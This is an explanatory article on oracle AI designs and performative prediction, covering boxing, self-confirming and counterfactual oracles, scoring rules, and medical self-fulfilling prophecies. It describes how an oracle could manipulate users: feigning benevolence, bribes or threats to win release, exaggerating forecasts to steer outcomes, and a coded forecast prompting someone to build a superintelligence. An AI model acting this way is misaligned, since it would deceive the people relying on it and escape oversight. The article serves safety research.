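# Counterfactual and self-confirming oracles: how a predictive AI might avoid manipulating its users

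## Oracles and predictions that change what they predict

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Most of the discussion concerns oracles that make predictions, such as the price of a share in three months or the chance that a project succeeds. People act on these predictions, so a prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. There are two broad ways to deal with this. A self-confirming oracle is judged by what happens after people read its answer, so a good answer is one that still holds once it is public. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

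### Why confine an AI to answering questions

According to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and a system well above that level would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Getting the goals right had turned out harder than expected. An oracle is a way to put that problem off, since a system's goals may matter less if what it can do is restricted. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) compared oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. He thought genies and sovereigns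 were obviously dangerous, and asked whether oracles, which looked more benign, really were.

The idea is still in use. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) groups it with "Scientist AI", a current research programme for systems that report what they believe about the world and don't pursue goals in it.

The physical part of confining an AI is called "boxing", which means closing every channel to the outside except the one that carries its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box and argue that the answers themselves are still a risk. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might feign benevolence, offer bribes, make threats, or give answers whose consequences indirectly lead to its release. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out,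 and succeeded surprisingly often. These experiments are thin evidence about machines, but the persuader was only human, and an AI might be more persuasive.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal model, the oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one output on the list, *e*, would eventually get it released. Release earns the highest possible reward and everything else earns strictly less, so an oracle that maximises reward picks *e*. Because the model assumes that *e* exists, it gives no evidence about how likely such an output is to exist in practice. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose pessimistic assumptions deliberately, reasoning that a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one.

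Escape is the dramatic case. The everyday case needs no hostile system and no box, only a forecast that people believe.

### Reaction functions and self-confirming predictions

Suppose a charity asks an oracle how likely its appeal is to reach its target, and then publishes the answer, a probability *p*. Potential donors read it. If the charity publishes nothing, the appeal has a probability of 0.4 of reaching the target. That figure is the *baseline*, the outcome to be expected with no published answer. If the charity publishes *p*, the probability becomes

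r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The rule r is the *reaction function*: it gives the outcome, or the outcome's probability, for each answer that the charity might publish. Here every ten percentage points added to the forecast add five to the real chance, because people give more readily to an appeal that looks likely to succeed. A forecast of zero puts donors off and leaves a chance of 0.3, which is worse than silence. (Silence and a forecast of zero are different acts, and this is why the baseline needs stating separately from the function.)

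A *self-confirming prediction* is an answer that is correct once people have read it and acted on it. In symbols, it solves p = r(p), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of r. In the example:

p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.3, so p = 0.6.

If the published number is 0.6, the probability becomes 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. No other number matches the probability it produces, because a straight line with slope 0.5 can cross the line r(p) = p only once. A prediction is "correct" here if the published number equals the probability the event then has. At a probability of 0.6, the appeal will still fall short four times in ten.

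Machine learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for prediction that influences the outcome being predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two familiar cases. A video service that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely and so helps to fulfil the prediction. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which fills the road and so helps to defeat the prediction. Until recently, the standard theory of machine learning covered neither case, because it assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the process generating the data.

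### Can a public forecast be correct?

Social scientists had worried about the problem long before. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the outcome being forecast. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, uses a standard example from the philosophical literature, in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. The growers believe him and turn their land to other uses, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

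Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They supposed that a correct private prediction was possible and asked whether a correct public one was too. They first argued that anyone who can predict privately must already know how people form expectations and act on them. Such a forecaster knows the reaction function and can search it for a forecast that would come true if published.

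The second step was to show that a forecast that comes true when announced must exist if two conditions hold. The quantity must have finite lower and upper bounds, and the reaction function must be continuous, meaning it has no jumps. The result then follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem. For a single quantity, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove it with a drawing. They draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, and add the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve of reactions starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve stays inside the square and has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In the charity's case, the curve starts at 0.3 when the forecast is 0, ends at 0.8 when the forecast is 1, and meets the diagonal at 0.6. By the same reasoning, the wheat economist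 should have announced a smaller fall in price, one that would persuade just enough growers to switch for that price to result.

Simon applied the argument to elections, where a poll can draw voters to the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the likely loser (an underdog effect). In either case, there is some figure that would come true if it were published.

Harel regards the logic as impeccable, so critics can attack only the assumptions, and several have attacked continuity. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), so the reaction cannot be a continuous function over the whole range. This objection seems much weaker with a million voters, because the steps are so small. Thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose that a dam will certainly fail if the published risk is below 0.5, because nobody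 then repairs it, and will certainly hold if the published risk is 0.5 or more. No published risk can be correct, because the true risk is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even for otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

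Perdomo has since shown a way to handle the jumps. His forecaster may choose at random among several predictions, which must match outcomes on average across a collection of statistical tests that the user chooses in advance. For the dam, a forecaster who tosses a coin between 0.49 and 0.51 predicts 0.5 on average, and the dam fails half the time. A test too coarse to tell 0.49 from 0.51 will find nothing wrong. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently without assuming continuity, in many cases about as easily as in ordinary machine learning. He also proves that the forecasts can be worthless, since a forecaster can pass every continuous test and yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. The dam's forecaster is close to that, because it always predicts about one half even though each announcement determines whether the dam fails.

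So Morgenstern was wrong to think that influence by itself rules out a correct public forecast. But the 1954 theorem shows only that at least one such forecast exists. There may be several, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing which to publish.

### Influence and manipulation

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and the money and effort that go into the company depend on it. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, the actual probability becomes 0.1, and the same holds for 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-confirming, but unstable. The oracle must therefore choose one of three correct answers, and its choice affects whether the company succeeds.

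Heitzig accepts this influence, because people consult an oracle for information that might change what they do. He worries about the oracle's freedom to choose its answer, which a capable system could use to steer towards outcomes it favours. An oracle *influences* the founder when she learns something from its answer and acts on it. It *manipulates* her when it selects the answer because of how the answer will change what she does, for instance if it reports 0.1 because a failed company is easier to predict than a thriving one. The published number and the founder's response may be the same in both cases, so the two cannot always be told apart from the answer alone.

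Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a related distinction for predictive models in general. A model can do well by *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, or by *steering*, which means shifting the world towards a state where the model's errors are smaller. Whether an oracle learns or steers depends a good deal on how its makers score it.

The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The common choice is squared error with a minus sign, so that higher scores are better. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, if the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster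 can't change the first term but can make the second zero by reporting q.

That argument treats q as fixed, as it is when the forecast is about rain. But donors and investors respond to forecasts about what they will do, so q changes with p and the forecaster can influence the first term. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report is best), there are cases in which a self-confirming prediction exists but another prediction scores better.

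The period over which the oracle collects its score also matters. An *episode* is one question with its answer and score, and an episodic oracle maximises only the current episode's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this crucial for one of their two designs, an oracle that may choose only from a short list of safe answers. If that oracle maximised its score over several episodes, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

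Armstrong's other design, the counterfactual oracle, changes the scoring. Now and then a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only those hidden answers are scored. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked him whether such a design was needed. An ordinary machine-learning system fits a function to past data and reports what the function gives for the new case, and nothing in that procedure picks an answer for its effect on the future. Armstrong called a system of this kind a backward-facing oracle and contrasted it with a forward-looking one, which chooses its answer to minimise the expected error on the outcome still to come. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he conceded that the oracle needs no reward function and that a plain predictor of the next observation will do, but he kept the hidden answers.

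## Why rewarding accuracy can reward influence

An obvious way to train an oracle is to publish its answers, wait for the outcomes and reward it for accuracy. But an answer can be perfectly accurate once people have read it and still be unrelated to what would have happened if they hadn't. Also, if an oracle chooses its answers to score well, a false answer can score better than a self-confirming one.

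### Accurate answers with no link to the baseline

In Armstrong's example, a perverse donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift. If the prediction is £P, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for £(P − 1). A prediction of £1,000,000 brings in £999,999, and a prediction of £500 brings in £499. The only accurate prediction is £0, because the gift can't go any lower. If the donor adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, the most the donor will give. The results are the same whether the donor changes the amount by a penny or by £100.

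The original cheque is the baseline, and it plays no part in the calculation. Whatever its amount, the accurate prediction would still be at one end of the range. The same is true of the charity appeal with the reaction function r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Its self-confirming answer is 0.6, and would still be 0.6 if the baseline, the appeal's chance of success with no prediction, were 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.4.

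For any straight-line reaction function a + bp with b below 1, the self-confirming answer is a/(1 − b). Here b measures how strongly people follow the forecast p. When b is close to 1, small differences in a produce large differences in the answer. If b is 0.99, then a = 0.001 gives an answer of 0.1, while a = 0.009 gives 0.9. The perverse donor is the limiting case, where b equals 1 and a single pound is enough to push the answer to the end of the range.

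Asking for less precision doesn't restore the link. If a prediction only has to be within a pound, every sum from £0 to £2,000,000 counts as accurate. Their average, £1,000,000, matches the cheque only by coincidence, since the average would be the same if the cheque had been for £50. Armstrong adds that if the donor deviated from the prediction by £1 in one arbitrary part of the range and by £2 elsewhere, predictions in that part would be the most accurate.

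Sometimes no prediction can be accurate. Suppose the donor gives a pound more than the oracle predicts, up to a prediction of £1,999,999, and nothing if the prediction is higher. Every prediction up to that limit is a pound too low, and a prediction of £2,000,000 is £2,000,000 too high. The sudden drop breaks the continuity condition, as the dam did. An oracle that minimises its error would score equally well with any figure from £0 to £1,999,999, so the charity's income depends on a choice that the scoring doesn't determine.

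Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this. They usually decide how much to give for their own reasons, and they can't give more than they have. He thinks true self-fulfilling predictions occur mostly in areas such as politics, where the outcome was already so close that a prediction could change it. If so, self-confirming answers will usually be fairly close to the baseline. He makes an exception for predictions that lead people to try something new.

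Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks an oracle to predict next year's profit, and the oracle answers zero. The owner assumes it has foreseen a serious problem and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the oracle had answered ten million dollars, the owner might have looked for a project that could earn that much and put all the money into the one long shot available. With the extra funding, the project might have succeeded. Either answer could be accurate without showing the owner how the business was doing.

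The example depends on the owner mistaking "zero" for a report on the business, when it is only a number that comes true if the owner believes it. An owner who knew this might carry on as before, and then zero would no longer be self-confirming. So the reaction function depends partly on what readers think the oracle is doing.

### When a false answer scores better

A forward-looking oracle takes the effect of its own answer into account when it minimises its expected error. It need not give the self-confirming answer, even though no other answer is correct, as in the example of the charity appeal.

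Let the score be squared error. If the oracle publishes p, the chance of success becomes q = 0.3 + 0.5p. By the same formula as for the rain forecast, the expected error is

L(p) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)² = q − 2pq + p².

Putting in the value of q gives

L(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected error falls as p rises, so it is lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.20. At the self-confirming answer, p = 0.6, it is 0.24. The oracle therefore announces that success is certain, although the true chance after the announcement is only 0.8.

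The reason is easier to see with the two terms side by side, q(1 − q) for uncertainty and (p − q)² for misreporting.

| Published p | Resulting chance q | Uncertainty | Misreporting | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Above 0.6, the oracle exaggerates and incurs the loss shown in the misreporting column. But the exaggeration also persuades donors, which makes success more likely and the outcome less uncertain. The oracle gains more from the reduced uncertainty than it loses by misreporting.

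*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post by Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues that preceded the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, explains the incentive with a betting market. Suppose a trader has bought many tickets, at every price up to 60p, that each pay £1 if the appeal succeeds. Buying one more at 61p raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.605. The new ticket is worth half a penny less than it cost, but every ticket the trader already holds has gained half a penny. The trader will therefore pay more for a ticket than it is worth in order to make the appeal more likely to succeed.

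The best report for the charity is exactly 1 only because a slope of 0.5 makes the p² terms cancel. If people follow the forecast less closely, the exaggeration shrinks. With r(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the self-confirming answer is still 0.6, but the best report is about 0.63, which produces a true chance of about 0.61. More generally, for squared error and a reaction function with slope b, the blog post's formula gives

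p − r(p) = b(p − ½)

whenever the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. The misstatement grows with the strength of the influence and with the distance from one half. If people react against forecasts, b is negative, and the oracle does best by understating how lopsided the odds are.

When reports strongly influence the outcome, an oracle can get a good record through that influence. Suppose r(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p. The self-confirming answer is again 0.6, but the best report is 1, which raises the true chance to 0.96. A user who checked the oracle's record would find it off by only four percentage points, compared with twenty in the original example, even though the oracle has moved the chance much further from 0.6.

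### Can a different scoring rule prevent this?

Like squared error, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. It is the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gave to what happened. Developers minimise the negative of this score when they train large language models to predict text. If the oracle calls an outcome certain and is wrong, the penalty is infinite. This stops the charity's oracle from announcing certain success, but the report that maximises its expected score is still about 0.82, after which the true chance is about 0.71.

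Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that such misreporting is the normal case. If a reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the probability is zero that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 will also be self-confirming. The table suggests why. Near a self-confirming answer, the error from a small misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, because the square of a small number is tiny. But the misstatement usually changes the uncertainty of the outcome in proportion to its size, so a small misstatement in the right direction lowers the expected penalty overall. With squared error, the best report and the self-confirming answer coincide only if readers ignore small changes in the forecast at that point, or if the self-confirming answer is exactly one half.

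A reader of the blog post asked whether a scoring rule could give an honest 0.5 the same expected score as an honest 0.9, so that the oracle gained nothing from certainty. No strictly proper rule can do this at every probability, because the expected score for honest reports, plotted against the probability, must bend upwards throughout and so can't be flat. The curvature that rewards honesty about the weather therefore also rewards influence over donors.

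Some proper rules even favour a particular outcome. Suppose the oracle's score is the negative of its squared error, plus one point if the event happens. The extra point is harmless in a rain forecast because the forecaster can't make it rain, so reporting its true belief is still best. In the charity example, the extra point rewards the oracle for making the appeal succeed. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* uses an equivalent rule to prove that a proper rule can favour either outcome.

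Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-confirming. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected error of 0.09, so an AI rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the answer that makes a run unlikely. Under their formula for the readers' reaction, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and cuts the expected error to 0.054.

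The blog post goes further and warns that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under the control of an AI. The mathematics doesn't establish this. In these models the oracle can act only by publishing a number, and how much it can influence events depends on how people react. In the charity example, no announcement can raise the chance above 0.8.

If there are only two possible outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can keep the oracle's misstatement small. The designer needs to know an upper limit on how far a one-point change in the forecast can move the true probability. For any such limit and any tolerance, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper scoring rule under which the oracle's best reports stay within the tolerance. The penalty for a small misstatement grows exponentially with the probability of the event, and if it grows steeply enough,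 it exceeds what the oracle gains from the extra influence.

To keep the charity's forecast within one percentage point of the truth, the rule must penalise a small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might predict badly where the penalties are small, and the paper proves that every rule with this guarantee has similarly uneven penalties. The rule also does not make the oracle neutral between self-confirming answers. In the bank example, it would favour an answer close to 0.9, which would lead to a run.

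Even this remedy fails when a question has three or more possible outcomes, as most questions people would want to ask do, such as which of five candidates will win or which range a price will fall into. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, given only a limit on the oracle's influence, no proper scoring rule can then make the misstatement as small as the designer likes. When the influence is small, the best available guarantee allows an error roughly proportional to it. Later work on joint scoring rules changes the setup as well as the formula by making several predictors compete.

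To estimate the size of the errors, they simulated questions with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best report for each, abandoning 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors on the five probabilities. For example, a distance of 0.10 could mean that one outcome's probability is seven percentage points too high and another's is seven points too low.

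The paper concludes that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting. But the simulations used randomly generated reaction functions rather than observations of how readers behave, so they can't show how large a real oracle's errors would be. They do suggest that the problem isn't limited to carefully chosen examples. In the two-outcome simulations, an oracle with little influence could still make fairly large errors, depending on where the self-confirming answer lay.

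### Optimal and stable predictions

Researchers who study performative prediction have names for the two kinds of answer. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would have a better expected score, counting each prediction's effect on the outcome. It is *performatively stable* if, given the outcomes it brings about, no other prediction would have a better expected score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the self-confirming ones.

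For the charity, a forecast of 1 is optimal and 0.6 is stable. Suppose the oracle has announced 1, so the chance of success is 0.8. If the chance stayed at 0.8, reporting 0.8 instead would cut the oracle's expected error from 0.20 to 0.16. But publishing 0.8 would lower the chance to 0.7. If the oracle keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that the last forecast produced, it publishes 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, halving its distance from 0.6 each time.

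Each correction in this procedure adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome fixed, so none rewards influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several learning methods of this kind, including a repeated form of ordinary gradient descent, lead to self-confirming answers under suitable conditions. Treutlein and Hudson study the same idea as a way to train oracles in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A "stop-gradient" makes the training algorithm treat a quantity, in this case the outcome, as a constant.

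An oracle trained in this way would report what it believed and have no incentive to exaggerate. Its answers could still be far from the baseline, though, and when several answers are self-confirming, the one it gives depends on its first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads down to 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.7 leads up to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues count it as an advantage that the outcome depends on such accidents rather than on the oracle's choice. This is safer than letting the oracle choose a run because runs are easy to predict, but a first forecast of 0.7 would still make a run likely.

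### Could an oracle learn manipulation gradually?

The derivations so far assume that the oracle can already predict how people will react to its forecasts. Armstrong argued that it could learn this gradually. He agreed that a system with a long record of ordinary stock-market forecasts was unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. But ordinary forecasts also change behaviour a little, and the system would learn which of them most reliably came true. He expected it to become fairly standard for the system to forecast zero profit and for shareholders to then close the company. More extreme manipulation would then be an extension of what the system was already doing.

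The charity example supports part of this argument. Expected error falls steadily as the forecast rises from 0.6 to 1, so an oracle could move between them in small steps that each slightly improved its score. It would not need a plan or a theory of donors. It would only need to vary its answers and keep the variations that scored well. However, the feedback would be noisy. Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.65 differ in expected error by only 0.005, and detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take nearly 5,000 appeals at each figure. No charity runs that many appeals, but an online service that makes millions of predictions a day would have enough data within hours.

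The result also depends on how the system learns. If it only shifts each forecast towards what happened, and never compares how well different forecasts scored, it will drift to 0.6 and stay near there. This moves donors away from the baseline of 0.4, even though the system hasn't learned to influence anyone. One critic made a similar objection to Armstrong, arguing that a simple predictor learns from past data, which contains no examples of the exotic strategies he feared. The objection is weaker once the data include the system's own published forecasts and people's reactions to them.

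Gradual learning would not lead an oracle to every manipulative prediction. In Armstrong's most extreme example, an oracle predicts a company profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and turned into letters of the alphabet, the digits spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which then earns the predicted sum. A plain forecast of £190 billion carries no message and would be wrong, so an oracle couldn't reach the coded number by gradually improving its score. It would need to understand its readers well enough to work out their reaction in advance. Armstrong claims that practice with ordinary forecasts would build this understanding, which is plausible for a very capable general system, but he had no experiment to support it. Gradual learning is a much more plausible route to simple exaggeration than to coded messages.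 Whether ordinary training produces a system that seeks influence at all is a separate question.

### Accurate medical predictions that cause harm

In medicine, accurate predictions can do harm even when no such system is involved. Doctors use statistical models to predict outcomes such as survival, and some hospitals give or withhold treatment according to whether the prediction passes a threshold. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical medical centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those who are likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects,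 so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

A made-up example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose that 50 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 35 of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 50 have fast-growing tumours, and 25 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 15 without it. Before the change, 60 of the 100 patients survive, and afterwards only 50 do. Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model looks better, because the patients with poor prospects now do even worse.

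In the paper, a model is "self-fulfilling" if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start to use it. This condition is looser than p = r(p). The centre's model predicted a survival rate of 50% for fast-growing tumours, and the rate is now 30%, so its figure is wrong even though its ranking has improved. If the centre refits the model to the new data, it will predict 30%. That prediction is self-confirming in the strict sense, because it leads to these patients going untreated, and their survival rate without treatment is 30%.

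Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that harmful models of this kind exist even in a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. They also ran a numerical experiment with a standard statistical model of survival. Harmful cases appeared without unusually strong treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiment used no patient data, so it shows that such cases can easily arise but not how often they do.

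A model can also look worse because it helps people. If it correctly identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then prevent many of those attacks, its predictions will look less accurate. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Checking *calibration*, or how closely predicted rates match actual ones, doesn't solve the problem. The paper proves that in its setting a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment had no effect.

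Evidence from real hospitals is harder to find. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, reports that medical researchers have observed self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions, and that these affected survival. Some conditions for the harm are also part of normal practice. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. That may well be right for those patients, but doctors can't conclude from a score that predicts survival under past treatment that more treatment would help them little.

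The harm can also keep people from discovering it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies venovenous ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, these patients might benefit from it, but the hospital would never find out because none of them receives it.

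None of these models has a motive. The radiotherapy model is a formula fitted to old records, and it receives no reward when a patient dies as predicted. The medical centre does the damage when it assumes that patients with poor prospects have little to gain from treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines such a prophecy by three conditions, none of which concerns the predictor's motives: people find the prediction credible, they act on it, and the patient's situation is sensitive to how they act. So the medical work is no evidence that an AI would choose its answers to influence people. It does establish that an institution can by itself turn an accurate prediction into a harmful one, and that removing an oracle's incentive to manipulate would not be enough to prevent this.

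Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients with a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without it, then compares how their patients fare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers an AI that keeps learning from the results of its own decisions, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would leave the system with less data to learn from, and the shortage would grow as more doctors came to rely on its predictions.

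## Backward-facing oracles: fitting a function to past data

In 2018 Christiano asked Armstrong whether developers could build an oracle the way these medical models were built, by fitting a function to old records. He wanted to know whether ordinary learning already lacked the incentive that hiding answers was meant to remove. He had nothing against hiding answers and had himself proposed "counterfactual oversight", in which the developer trains the system on a random subset of its answers, chosen only after the system has answered. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates this with Armstrong's erasure.

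### How the fitting works

Each past question leaves a pair (x, y), where x is the background information the oracle had and y is the outcome. Call the oracle's forecast z. A forward-looking oracle chooses z to minimise

E[(z − y)²],

where y is still to come and may depend on z. A backward-facing oracle instead chooses a function f to minimise

(f(x₁) − y₁)² + (f(x₂) − y₂)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)² + penalty(f),

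and then reports f(x) for the new x. The penalty grows with the complexity of f, to discourage functions that merely reproduce accidents in the data. Machine-learning researchers call this regularisation.

Every outcome in that sum has already happened, so no candidate function can improve its fit by influencing anyone. Suppose the charity has been publishing a forecast of 0.6 and 60% of its appeals have succeeded. On that record, a constant forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24, and a constant forecast of 1 has an error of 0.40. If the charity actually published 1, the error would fall to 0.20, but the record contains no appeals where it did that, so this improvement doesn't affect the fit.

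Christiano later argued, for much the same reason, that a developer could train on all the data, not only the hidden answers. Training usually looks for the settings that best predict data already collected. Other versions of the model may have been in use while that data was collected, but the settings being tested were not, so they can't score better by having influenced it.

If nobody reads the forecasts, a backward-facing oracle and a counterfactual oracle behave in much the same way, so Armstrong focused on the case where people always read them.

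### Drifting to a self-confirming answer

In the simplest case the background information is useless, and every question is a fresh instance of the same problem. If we ignore the penalty, the best-fitting function is then a constant equal to the mean of the past outcomes. With n past outcomes and a forecast of z, the next outcome is r(z) on average, and the mean becomes

z + (r(z) − z)/(n + 1).

The forecast moves towards whatever it has just brought about, and stops moving only where r(z) = z.

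Suppose the charity has run ten appeals without publishing a prediction, and four succeeded. The oracle first predicts 0.4, the baseline. Publishing 0.4 raises the chance of success to 0.5, so the mean begins to rise. On average, it reaches about 0.54 after 100 appeals, including the first ten, and 0.58 after 1,000. It approaches 0.6, whereas a forward-looking oracle would announce 1.

In Armstrong's example, the outcome is the square of the published forecast, r(z) = z², so forecasts of 0 and 1 are both self-confirming. If the first recorded outcome is 0.9, the oracle forecasts 0.9 and the next outcome is 0.81. The oracle then forecasts the mean of the two, 0.855, which produces an outcome of 0.731 and lowers the mean to 0.814. The forecasts fall toward 0 in the same way from any first outcome strictly between 0 and 1. The oracle stays at 1 only if every recorded outcome was exactly 1.

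This holds even when a forecast of 1 would be more accurate. Suppose outcomes scatter by about 0.1 around their average when the forecast is near 0, and don't scatter at all when it is 1. The expected squared error is then 0.01 for a forecast of 0 and zero for a forecast of 1. A forward-looking oracle would announce 1, while the backward-facing oracle still ends up at 0.

If r(z) = −z³ + 1.5z, setting r(z) equal to z gives z³ = 0.5z, so there are three self-confirming answers, 0 and ±1/√2 (about ±0.707). A forecast of 0.1 produces an outcome of 0.149, which is further from 0, and a forecast of −0.1 produces −0.149. Two copies of the same oracle, asked about the same world, will therefore end up at opposite answers if one began with a small positive outcome and the other with a small negative one.

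Random variation slightly favours the more predictable answer, because an unlucky run of outcomes can move the mean away from a noisy answer and into the range where it drifts towards another. Armstrong thought this tendency was very weak compared with the effects of early data, the shape of the reaction function and luck, and concluded that the backward-facing oracle doesn't minimise its error in any useful sense.

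### When does the forecast settle?

Whether a self-confirming answer attracts or repels nearby forecasts depends on the slope of the reaction function there and on how the oracle updates. If the slope is m and a forecast is a distance d from the self-confirming answer, the next outcome will be about m × d away from that answer.

An oracle that simply repeats the latest outcome goes from a distance of d to a distance of m × d. The distance shrinks only if m lies between −1 and 1. An oracle that reports the mean of n past outcomes goes from d to

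d × (1 − (1 − m)/(n + 1)).

The distance grows if m is above 1. If m is below 1, the distance shrinks once n is large enough, no matter how negative m is, because each new outcome then moves the mean too little for the forecast to keep overshooting.

For z², the slope is 0 at 0 and 2 at 1. For the cubic, it is 1.5 at 0 and 0 at the two outer answers, and for the charity it is 0.5 everywhere. In these cases both ways of updating lead to the same kind of answer. They differ on r(z) = 4z(1 − z), which Armstrong gave as a case where the oracle might never settle because no self-confirming answer is attractive. The self-confirming answers are 0, with a slope of 4, and 3/4, with a slope of −2. The forecasts below start from an outcome of 0.7.

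| Forecast | Repeating the latest outcome | Reporting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2nd | 0.840 | 0.770 |
| 3rd | 0.538 | 0.749 |
| 4th | 0.994 | 0.750 |
| 5th | 0.022 | 0.750 |

Armstrong's worry therefore applies to an oracle that repeats the latest outcome, but not to the averaging oracle he had just described, which reaches 3/4 almost immediately.

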